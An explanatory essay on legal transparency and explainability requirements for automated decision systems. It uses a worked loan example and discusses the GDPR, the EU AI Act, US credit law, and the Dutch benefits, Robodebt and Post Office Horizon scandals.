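# Transparency and explainability requirements for machine-learning systems: when they can be met and what to do when they cannot

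## Written rules, learned models and two routes to transparency

Transparency and explainability requirements are legal or regulatory duties to make automated decisions understandable to people who have some claim to an explanation, such as someone refused a bank loan or the official who supervises the bank. Financial supervisors, for example, generally expect firms to be able to explain the AI models they use for critical activities, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements.

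How hard the duty is to meet depends a great deal on where the decision procedure came from. In a written-rule system, such as a program that checks eligibility for a benefit, people write the rules and a computer applies them. In a learned model, an algorithm fits the procedure to data, usually records of past cases. Some learned models are small enough for a person to follow from input to output. The literature calls these "inherently interpretable"; a plainer word is "readable". Opaque models are too large or too complex to follow, even with full access.

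### One loan decision in three forms

Take an applicant who earns 28,000 a year, owes 12,600 (45% of income), has missed no payments and has been in the same job for one year. The figures are illustrative. A lender could decide the case with a written rule:

1. Refuse if yearly income is below 20,000.
2. Refuse if debt is more than 40% of yearly income.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Anyone can work out that the applicant fails at line 2, and can work out the result for every other possible applicant too. It is also clear that the applicant could get approved by paying off 1,400, which would bring the debt down to exactly 40%. The three lines don't explain why the limit is 40% and not 50%. Somebody at the lender picked the figure, and there may or may not be a memo about it. The lines also don't show whether the people they exclude would have defaulted, or whether a clerk typed the income correctly.

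The lender could instead use a scorecard, with points fitted to its records of past loans and approval at 60 or more.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Yearly income | under 20,000: 0; 20,000 to 30,000: 15; over 30,000: 25 |
| Debt as a share of income | over 40%: 5; 20% to 40%: 20; under 20%: 30 |
| Missed payments in the last two years | two or more: 0; one: 10; none: 30 |
| Time in current job | under two years: 5; two years or more: 15 |

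Our applicant gets 15 + 5 + 30 + 5 = 55 and misses by five points. Paying off the 1,400 would lift the total to 70, and another year in the job would lift it to 65, so either would be enough. This is as easy to read as the rule was, even though the points were learned from data, so a learned model need not be opaque. A statistical procedure set the points so that the totals would separate repaid loans from defaulted ones, and nobody decided that a single missed payment should lower the total by 20 points. The lender can explain the 20 only by saying that it fitted best, which might reflect something lasting about borrowers or something peculiar about the people this lender used to serve.

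Now suppose the lender uses a neural network with 400 inputs per applicant and three layers of 1,000 units each. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a separate weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The network has about 2.4 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. It estimates our applicant's chance of default at 0.31, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.25.

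A reader who has the complete file of weights can reproduce the 0.31. Doing this by hand, at one multiplication a second, would take about 28 days of nonstop work, and the reader would still not know the reason for the result. No single line in the file covers debt. The debt figure goes into a thousand units at once, and its effect in each depends on the other inputs. Suppose one unit takes twice the debt ratio, subtracts three times the years in the job, adds one, and outputs zero if the total is negative. For our applicant the total is 0.9 − 3 + 1 = −1.1, so the output is zero, and cutting the debt to 40% does not change it. For someone with the same debt and only six months in the job, the total is 0.4, and the same cut lowers it to 0.3. Even in this single unit, the effect of debt differs between applicants, and the later layers mix thousands of such outputs.

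Because of this non-linearity, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues hold that nobody can conclusively attribute a deep network's output to combinations of its inputs. Approximate attributions do exist, and banks use them. Large language models are even harder to explain because they have billions of parameters and pick each next word partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs.

### Where the weights come from

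Designers of a learned system usually choose the possible labels, such as "safe" and "risky" for a loan client, and the features that describe each case. They do not design the decision function, as Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) explain in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*. A learning algorithm generates it from labelled examples by searching for the parameters that score best on some measure of performance.

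For a neural network, the search typically starts from random weights. The algorithm computes outputs for a batch of past loans, compares them with what happened to those loans, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the final weights are the model. Because each weight comes from arithmetic over the whole data set, there is no author who can explain what it is for. A second run from a different random start would usually end in different weights with much the same error rate. The training code may be short and readable, which can mislead people, because publishing it would show how the lender searched for the weights but very little about what they do.

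Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency*, describes machine learning as the reverse of classical programming. Humans used to supply both the rules and the data, but now they supply the data and the computer comes up with the rules. Much of the appeal is in finding patterns that nobody knew about, since a lender could write down any pattern it already knew.

People still decide, and write down, which records to train the network on, what counts as "risky" and where to set the cut-off. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that moving a cut-off trades one kind of error against another. If the lender moved its cut-off from 0.25 to 0.35, it would turn away fewer people who would have repaid and take on more who would not. The cut-off is a policy choice that anyone can read as a single number, although nobody can read the function it is applied to.

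### What disclosure can and cannot cure

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the complexity of the algorithms themselves. Earlier debate had tended to conflate them, as the blogger at Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) admitted doing. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) adopts her division. The division is useful mainly because the causes have different remedies.

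Secrecy makes a system opaque when its owner could disclose the procedure but chooses not to. The standard example is COMPAS, a program that several US states have used to score defendants' and prisoners' risk of reoffending. Its scores rest on 137 questions, and Walmsley notes that the company treats the calculation as a trade secret. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity entirely, but it can also help people game the system. If applicants knew that a CV scanner favoured certain universities, they could add the names in invisible white text. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) also notes that ending secrecy may not always be desirable.

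Lack of expertise is a limitation of the reader. Most people cannot read code, so publishing it does not help them until someone who can read it explains it. The scorecard therefore needs both disclosure and a page of explanation in plain language.

A complex system can remain hard to understand even after its workings are disclosed. Burrell attributes this difficulty to a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematical optimisation and "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (quoted in *Data over dialogue*, 2025). *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) notes that even experts and a system's own creators, with access to the source code, trained parameters and data sets, can find it difficult or impossible to see how these combine into a decision. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that someone competent to understand a machine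 in principle may fail in practice because it has too many weights to go through.

Hayes and colleagues compare two philosophers' definitions of opacity. Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Claus Beisbart objects that what is relevant depends on the aim of the inquiry, and defines opacity by how difficult it is to know and understand why an outcome has arisen. Beisbart's definition fits the loan network better, because the reader with the weights file has every element of the calculation and the only difficulty is understanding why it produces the outcome it does.

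Tschider (2021), in *Beyond the "Black Box"*, describes systems that keep learning while in use as dynamically inscrutable, because even a good explanation would hold only until the algorithm changed again. A lender can avoid this by freezing the weights between reviews. Complexity in general is also more of a choice than firms tend to admit. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that the decision-maker controls how opaque the algorithm is by choosing it, and may even gain from the opacity by escaping accountability. On that view, a lender that says its network cannot be explained still has to explain why it did not use the scorecard.

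### The direct and the indirect route

Direct transparency means understanding a decision by reading the procedure that produced it, as the written rule and the scorecard both allow. Indirect transparency means understanding why a decision was made through something other than the procedure, such as a computed explanation, a simplified copy of the model, or the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Neither term is standard, and the closest established terms are "inherently interpretable models" and "post-hoc explanation", which means computing an explanation of an output after the model has been trained. A language model's written reasoning doesn't fit neatly under either established term because it comes before the answer.

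For the loan network, the indirect route might yield a sentence such as "with debt at 38% of income, the loan would have gone through". This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. An applicant can use it without seeing the network's weights. Someone who reads the scorecard correctly has the real reason for a decision, but an explanation that stands apart from the decision procedure may not match what produced the output. How closely it matches is called its faithfulness, which has to be checked separately.

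Outcome testing belongs to neither route. Suppose the lender runs the network on 50,000 old loans and finds that it would have refused 9% of the people who repaid, and 14% of those in one district. These results might justify withdrawing the network, but they don't explain why our applicant got 0.31. Some writers stretch the word "transparency" to cover such figures. Hayes and colleagues, for example, report a scheme in which error rates count as "performance transparency". That usage is best avoided because it lets a lender claim transparency about decisions it cannot explain.

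Whether people always need an account is a separate question. Dancy (2023), in *Artificial Justice*, argues that justifying the use of an algorithm on people requires knowing how accurate it is, how it distributes the risk of error and, if it predicts what a person will do, which facts influence its output. None of this requires analysing the code. The accuracy figures come from outcome testing, but Dancy would find the influential facts by changing inputs and observing the output. That belongs to the indirect route because it helps explain why the system produced that output.

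### Transparency about the lender and about the model

Walmsley makes a different distinction, between outward and functional transparency. Outward transparency concerns the system's relations with developers, users and the media. It includes being open about the values and motives behind the system, portraying its abilities honestly, and telling people when they are dealing with a machine. Functional transparency concerns the system's inner workings.

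A lender can offer the same outward transparency for all three of its loan systems, because this requires only honesty. It could publish the network's purpose, training data and known error rates and still be unable to give the refused applicant a reason. A firm under pressure to "be transparent" will naturally offer outward transparency first.

Walmsley further divides functional transparency into type transparency, which concerns how the system weighs factors in general, and token transparency, which concerns a single decision. The scorecard gives both, since the general table and the applicant's details together determine the result. Token transparency may also be possible without type transparency. Even without a full account of a system, someone might explain one person's score by extreme values on a few key measures. Unfairness can likewise be general or particular. Statistics can reveal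 that a whole group is treated worse, but a single unfair refusal is harder to confirm because the lender can usually find a plausible story for it. Partly for that reason, Walmsley suggests that a right to contest decisions might stand in for functional transparency when it cannot be achieved.

### Explainability and interpretability

"Explainability" and "interpretability", the two most common terms in this field, have no settled meanings. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which a person can get an answer to "why did the model produce this output?", and interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand how the model works internally. They note that the US standards body NIST used the terms the opposite way in 2023, with explainability for how a system reached a decision and interpretability for why, including what the decision means to the user.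 A 2021 draft taxonomy from NIST was already close to this usage. It tied explainability to whether people can easily understand a model's operations, and interpretability to whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision.

Because the two vocabularies conflict, two compliance officers could sign opposite statements about the same system and both be right. With a tool that produces sound counterfactuals, the loan network is explainable but not interpretable in the Financial Stability Institute's vocabulary, and closer to the reverse in NIST's.

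Researchers use the two terms no more consistently. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study, found that participants in 10 of 15 interviews tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, as the Institute does. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) distinguishes the terms but then knowingly uses them interchangeably, and Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still found the terminology inconsistent. Anyone reading a requirement that uses either term should check the attached definition and its edition, because NIST (2026) has released a draft successor to its 2023 framework.

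## What a transparency requirement asks for, and for whom

Even when a requirement's terms are defined, how much explanation is enough depends on who will read it and what they have to do with it. A refused borrower and a bank supervisor might both ask why the loan network produced 0.31, and an answer that satisfies one could be useless to the other. Anyone judging a system should therefore write down the audience and the purpose before looking at the system. Otherwise they may be tempted to take whatever explanation the software produces and decide afterwards that it is what the law required.

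### Four readers

The refused applicant has to decide whether to contest the decision, and on what ground. They need to know which facts the lender used, because one may be wrong, and which counted against them. If the file lists an income of 18,000 for someone who earns 28,000, the applicant can spot the error from a list of inputs. It also helps to know what would have changed the result and who can reconsider it. The model's weights would not help the applicant decide. One person's explanation is weak evidence of discrimination, though, because the applicant cannot see how the lender treated anyone else.

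A loan officer who can overrule the network has perhaps ten minutes, before the letter goes out, to judge whether the network got this case wrong. The officer would be helped by a list of the network's known weaknesses (say, few self-employed people in the training records), a warning when an application falls under one of them, and some indication of what this score is based on. An explanation that makes a bad score look reasonable would do harm.

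Regulators checking legality examine thousands of decisions. They need to know whether the system uses a forbidden factor or a proxy for one, and what the firm did to find out. They can also demand material that no applicant will get, such as the training data, the internal test results and a chance to run the system on cases they choose. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets market surveillance authorities see a high-risk system's source code only after testing and audits have proved insufficient. Leaving the code until last makes sense for learned models, because it contains little of what determines their decisions.

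An accident investigator has to reconstruct one event: what the system received, which version was running, what it put out and what the people around it did. Logs matter most for this. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's records to establish that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and then kept switching its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each switch it discarded her earlier track, so it never predicted her path correctly. The investigators could establish all this without explaining why the network assigned one label rather than another, and discarding the track was a written design decision that engineers could change.

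### The Dutch childcare benefits case

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents on childcare benefit as fraudsters. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature or underpaying their own share of the costs, had to repay the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Many fell into lasting debt, and more than a thousand children from affected families went into care. A parliamentary inquiry described an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

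From 2013 the authority used a learned model to score applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that one of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that the officials received no information about why an application had scored high. Without this information, they could not act as the human check on the model that they were supposed to be. Parents could not find out what they had done wrong either, and some who asked for their files received pages that were almost completely blacked out.

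The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory. To reach that conclusion, it had to know that nationality was among the inputs and that the law gave no ground for using it, but it did not have to explain any parent's score. With access to the list of inputs, a regulator could have reached the same conclusion in 2013.

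The demand for full repayment, however, came from a strict reading of the law, not from the model. The highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. Parents given a perfect explanation of their risk scores would have known why the authority had picked them for a check, but they would have owed just as much. The explanation could have exposed the selection early enough for someone to challenge it.

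### Adequate for a purpose

Warner and Sloan (2021), in *Making Artificial Intelligence Transparent*, call a system "r-transparent" (transparent for a regulatory purpose) if regulators can explain why it makes its predictions and the explanation is adequate for the purpose at hand. Computer scientists call a system explainable if someone can explain any single prediction in terms people understand. Warner and Sloan consider this neither necessary nor sufficient for r-transparency.

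The loan network shows how it can be insufficient. The lender might have a tool that explains every refusal soundly but keep the results to itself. Or the regulator might receive all the explanations and still not learn what it needs to know. Suppose many of them correctly cite the applicant's postcode. If postcode closely tracks ethnic origin, it is a proxy variable, meaning a permitted factor that stands in for a forbidden one, and the regulator cannot discover that from the explanation of any single refusal. The regulator would need to learn why the network relies on postcode, for instance whether postcode still predicts default among people with the same income and debts.

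Explainability is not necessary either. Suppose the regulator wants to know only why the network refuses more people in one district than elsewhere. An auditor sets "years at current address" to the same value for everyone and reruns the network, and the gap disappears. That is an adequate explanation for the regulator's purpose, although nobody can say why our applicant got 0.31 and not 0.29.

The definition depends heavily on the word "adequate", and somebody has to decide what is adequate for each purpose. That is a reason to like the definition, since it makes a regulator commit to a purpose before asking for an explanation. It also still requires an account of *why*, so a table of refusal rates by district would not make the network r-transparent, however useful it might be. The idea applies beyond regulators too. One could ask whether a system is transparent for the applicant's purpose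 or the loan officer's, and expect different answers for the same network.

### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The main European duty towards the affected person comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where a lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the result. Under Article 15(1)(h) they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars argued for years over whether that phrase covered explanations of individual decisions or only a general description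 of the system, partly because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in a non-binding recital.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main question about what a company must disclose about an automated credit assessment. The court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) recounts that an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found insufficient credit standing. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had infringed the GDPR by withholding meaningful information about the logic, or at least by not adequately explaining why it could not provide it. The court that had to enforce this finding did not know what the company had to disclose, so it referred the question to the Court of Justice.

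The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Providing the algorithm alone is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Its purpose is to let the customer understand and challenge the decision, which a file of 2.4 million weights would not help anyone do.

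Under this ruling, a lender with a readable scorecard still has to explain it in plain language. A lender with an opaque network may be able to use an indirect explanation, but it must describe the procedure "actually" applied, which is a demanding standard. An explanation based on a simplified copy of the network would not meet that standard if the network had done something else. The ruling does not settle how a lender should prove that the explanation matches the network. "At 38% debt you would have been approved" is also a rather thin description of the principles applied, even when it is true.

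Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that believes this must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at risk.

In an earlier ruling, in December 2023, the same court held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. Without that ruling, the agency could avoid explaining the score by saying it had decided nothing, and the phone company could do so by saying it knew nothing about the score.

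These articles have not changed yet, but they may. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The campaign group EDRi welcomed a first compromise among the member states that dropped several of the Commission's changes, including its loosening of Article 22, but still wanted the whole package rejected (*The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

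Access requests are also in dispute. The Commission's proposal would give companies more room to refuse requests they consider abusive, including some that people make for reasons other than data protection. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports the view, from a European Trade Union Institute study, that the package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. A company could easily call that an ulterior purpose and refuse the request, in which case a right to an explanation would do the driver little good.

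### The AI Act and its moving dates

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for assessing people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits. The loan network and the scorecard would probably both qualify. The three-line written rule would not, because the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only executes rules set down by people. (Some expert systems, which draw inferences from encoded knowledge, do count.)

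Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the firm using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions covering accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable", so a provider could probably comply with an opaque model and a good manual. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 12 requires automatic logs, which would help the investigator.

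None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all three articles. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit and benefits, the start date moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, it moves to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley says the first delay was mainly because technical standards were late, which would have left companies having to prove compliance against benchmarks that did not exist.

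Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to ask the firm that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure, and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The current wording is on the *Article 86* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

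The right in Article 86 already exists on paper. The article is in Chapter IX, which the new regulation does not postpone, and the FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. The Austrian social affairs ministry had told people in a consumer manual (Sozialministerium, 2025) to expect the right on that date.

In practice, Article 86 may apply to few systems. The article that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act, so a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which has not been postponed. The lender has a better argument under the revised Article 111(2). If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed chapter takes effect, the Act applies to its operators only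 if its design changes significantly afterwards. Every high-risk system in use today meets that condition, so, read literally, the provision means that a lender that installed a network in 2026 would owe nobody an Article 86 explanation until the network was significantly redesigned after 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering only the postponed high-risk requirements, which would let applicants use Article 86 now. A court will probably have to decide which reading is correct.

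Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a benefits office that already runs a risk model like the Dutch one could have more than three years left to do so.

Even when fully applied, Article 86 fills a fairly narrow gap, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that the article may have limited practical impact because of the existing GDPR right. It should matter most where a person makes the final decision based on a machine's output, since Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The Dutch officials who checked high-scoring applications by hand were in roughly that position. To use the right, a parent would still have to know that a model was involved, and the duty to tell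 them is in the postponed part of the Act.

### Reasons for refusal in US credit law

US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It may not say only that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

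Under the official commentary to the regulation, the reasons a lender gives when it uses a scoring system must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. It must name the true factor even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. It need not explain how or why the factor counted against them, so "length of employment" is enough. The lender may choose the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed or among all applicants.

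The choice can change the answer. Take our applicant's scorecard points and suppose the averages are as follows.

| Factor | Applicant | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall | Average among all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 18 | 3 | 21 | 6 |
| Debt | 5 | 20 | 15 | 19 | 14 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 14 | none | 20 | none |
| Time in job | 5 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

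Both methods rank debt first, but one ranks time in the job second and the other ranks income second. Both letters would be honest and lawful, but they would give the applicant different ideas about what to work on. So even a model that anyone can read does not supply a unique list of reasons, and it would be unfair to expect one from an opaque model.

A lender using an opaque model must also establish that the factors it names drove the score. In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency responsible for Regulation B, concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau acknowledged that some lenders use post-hoc explanations, but warned that these are approximations, that lenders must be able to validate them, and that validation may be impossible for less interpretable models.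 In a second circular, in September 2023, it warned lenders against simply choosing the closest reason on its sample form. For example, if an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an accurate reason.

The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone who wants to cite the circulars should first check their current status. The duty to give specific principal reasons does not depend on the circulars, which interpreted the regulation without creating new obligations. The regulation's own text requires those reasons and makes no exception for complicated technology. Without the circulars, a lender would have more room to argue about how accurate an approximate explanation must be.

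### Model risk at US banks

Bank supervisors want models to be understood because a bad model can lose a bank a great deal of money. From 2011 the main US text on the subject was joint guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the new version, which covers model development, validation, monitoring and governance. Validation includes conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense, and outcomes analysis, which compares a model's results with what happened. A validator can analyse outcomes without understanding the model, but can hardly judge its conceptual soundness that way.

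The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software, unless statistical, economic or financial theory underlies its design or use. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), on the ground that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The three-line loan rule is therefore excluded, unless the lender derived its 40% limit from a statistical study. The network is covered. A large language model that reads applications and recommends refusals would be excluded, although it is the hardest of the three to explain.

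Leaving out written rules is easy to defend because a supervisor can read them. The case for leaving out generative AI is weaker. Its rapid change may be a good reason not to write detailed standards, which would soon be out of date, but it is also a reason for banks to be careful. The agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, which suggests they regard the gap as temporary.

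Even for the models it covers, the guidance is only advisory. The OCC states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that ignored it would still have to comply with Regulation B, which has no exemption for generative AI. US law therefore gives refused applicants a stronger claim to reasons than it gives supervisors to a well-understood model.

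### The duties side by side

| Duty | Audience | What must be explained | Which route could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Person subject to a solely automated decision | Which personal data the system used, and how, under the procedure actually applied | Direct, with a plain-language account; indirect if the explanation is faithful |
| AI Act Article 13 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Firm using a high-risk system | How to interpret the output, and the system's accuracy and limits | Either, together with test results |
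| AI Act Article 14 (same dates) | People overseeing the system | Enough about its limits and output to know when to override it | Either, if the information arrives before the decision takes effect |
| AI Act Article 86 (formally since August 2026; practical reach disputed) | Person adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Either; the firm can describe the system's role without explaining the model |
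| Regulation B | Refused credit applicant | The specific principal reasons | Direct for a scorecard; indirect if the lender can show that the reasons are accurate |
| US bank model-risk guidance of April 2026 (not enforceable) | Bank's validators and supervisors | Whether the design is sound and the results hold up | Direct for the design where possible, otherwise indirect; outcome testing for the results |

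## Reading written rules: when inspecting the code is enough

When people wrote a program's rules, an inspector can check them directly by reviewing the code. The inspector needs the law the program is meant to apply and the code that actually runs, including any tables of rates and limits it looks up. A supplier's flowchart is a poor substitute, because the mistake may be that the program doesn't follow the flowchart.

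The inspector takes a few real case files and works out each answer from the law alone, on paper, before running the program. If the answers differ, either the program or the inspector's working is wrong, and following the case through the program line by line will usually show where. The inspector then checks that every condition in the law has a line in the program that applies it, and that every line that affects the outcome has a basis in the law. The second check is easy to skip when the program seems to do everything the law requires.

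Boundaries need separate tests because ordinary files rarely fall exactly on them. The earlier loan rule refuses anyone whose debt is more than 40% of income. If a programmer typed "40% or more", almost every applicant would get the same answer, but the program would still refuse the one who paid off 1,400 to reach exactly 40%. A program that rounds to whole percentages before comparing would approve someone at 40.4%. One that reads an empty income field as zero would refuse the applicant at line 1.

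Inspecting the code works if the owner discloses the program, the program is short enough to read through, its rules seldom interact, and the inspector knows what data goes in. Interaction can matter more than length. Twenty independent rules need twenty checks, but if each rule can switch the others on or off, there are over a million possible combinations of active rules. Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* quotes the legal scholars Selbst and Barocas, who call rules inscrutable when they are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". That definition could also cover rules made without machine learning, such as a tax code.

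Written rules are much easier to make transparent than a large network, but they are not automatically transparent. UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a technology law centre in Sydney, argued that well-designed automation can make government more transparent, and blamed the failure of Australia's Robodebt scheme on poor design rather than automation itself. That seems fair but incomplete, because Robodebt's central rule was very simple and it still took years to stop.

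### Robodebt

Robodebt was a programme for recovering supposed overpayments from people on welfare benefits. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that administers the benefits. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that the system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with an average calculated from their yearly earnings in tax records.

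Tracing a single case by hand reveals the error. Suppose, for illustration, that someone earns 1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above 100. The person correctly reports zero income while on the benefit and receives the full amount. The yearly income of 13,000 averages 500 over 26 fortnights, so the program counts 500 as unreported income in every fortnight on the benefit. It calculates an overpayment of 200 a fortnight, or 2,600 in all, when the true figure is zero. An average matches the actual income in every fortnight only if income never changes, but the income of people who move on and off benefits does change.

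Deanna Amato's case followed this pattern. Victoria Legal Aid's *Deanna Amato's robo-debt case* (2019) recounts that the agency claimed $2,754 from her for a period of study in 2012. It sent letters to her old address, added a penalty when she did not reply and seized her tax refund. After she went to court, the government recalculated the debt as $1.48, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In November 2019 it conceded that the original debt was unlawful. The court noted in its orders that "no probative material" showed that the average reflected her actual income.

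An inspector comparing the program and the law in both directions would have stopped at the division by 26 and looked for the provision that allowed it. Outsiders found the problem without the code. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned about averaging in 2017, though he recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that". Pro Bono Australia reported that legal experts had set out the errors in law and arithmetic three years before the government gave in. The rule's simplicity let these critics make a short, correct argument, but they had no power to make anyone act on it.

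By then the government had received or recovered about $751 million from 381,000 people based on averaging, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The litigation was still going on in June 2026, when Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, considered a new settlement after new evidence had undone the first. That evidence came from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. The government accepted both recommendations, at least in principle.

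### Post Office Horizon

Britain's Post Office began installing the Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, had discovered before the rollout that Horizon could show losses that had never happened. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", and from 2000 to 2013 it prosecuted postmasters and branch staff based on that data. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held many thousands liable for losses that were not real.

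One postmaster, Lee Castleton, lost a civil case in 2007 over a shortfall of £22,963.34. The judge held that "the logic of the system is correct" and that the loss was "real, not illusory", in a ruling quoted in Post Office Scandal's *Ecce Chambers*. Twelve years later another High Court judge, Fraser (2019), listed 29 kinds of fault in Horizon in *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, five of which did not affect branch accounts. The Callendar Square fault, which he treated as a proven bug, had effects from 2000 to 2010, a period that includes the Castleton ruling.

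The two scandals call for different checks. Robodebt's program worked as officials intended, but their intention was unlawful. Horizon did not work as its designers intended, so a reviewer who compared only the intended accounting rules with the law would have found nothing wrong. Reading the code might have exposed some of the bugs, but probably not all. Fraser recorded faults introduced by earlier repairs, problems with replacement hardware, and communication failures that probably came from a telephone company's equipment or lines.

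To find faults like these, an inspector needs the branch's error logs and transaction records as well as the source code. The logs and records would have helped a postmaster accused of theft more than the code would. Complaints are also evidence, and postmasters began making them almost as soon as the system arrived. Using this evidence required no new technology, but the organisation had to be willing to consider that its software might be wrong.

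### The undecidability limit

Mathematics also limits what anyone can establish by analysing code. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Suppose a checker could do this. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will loop. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

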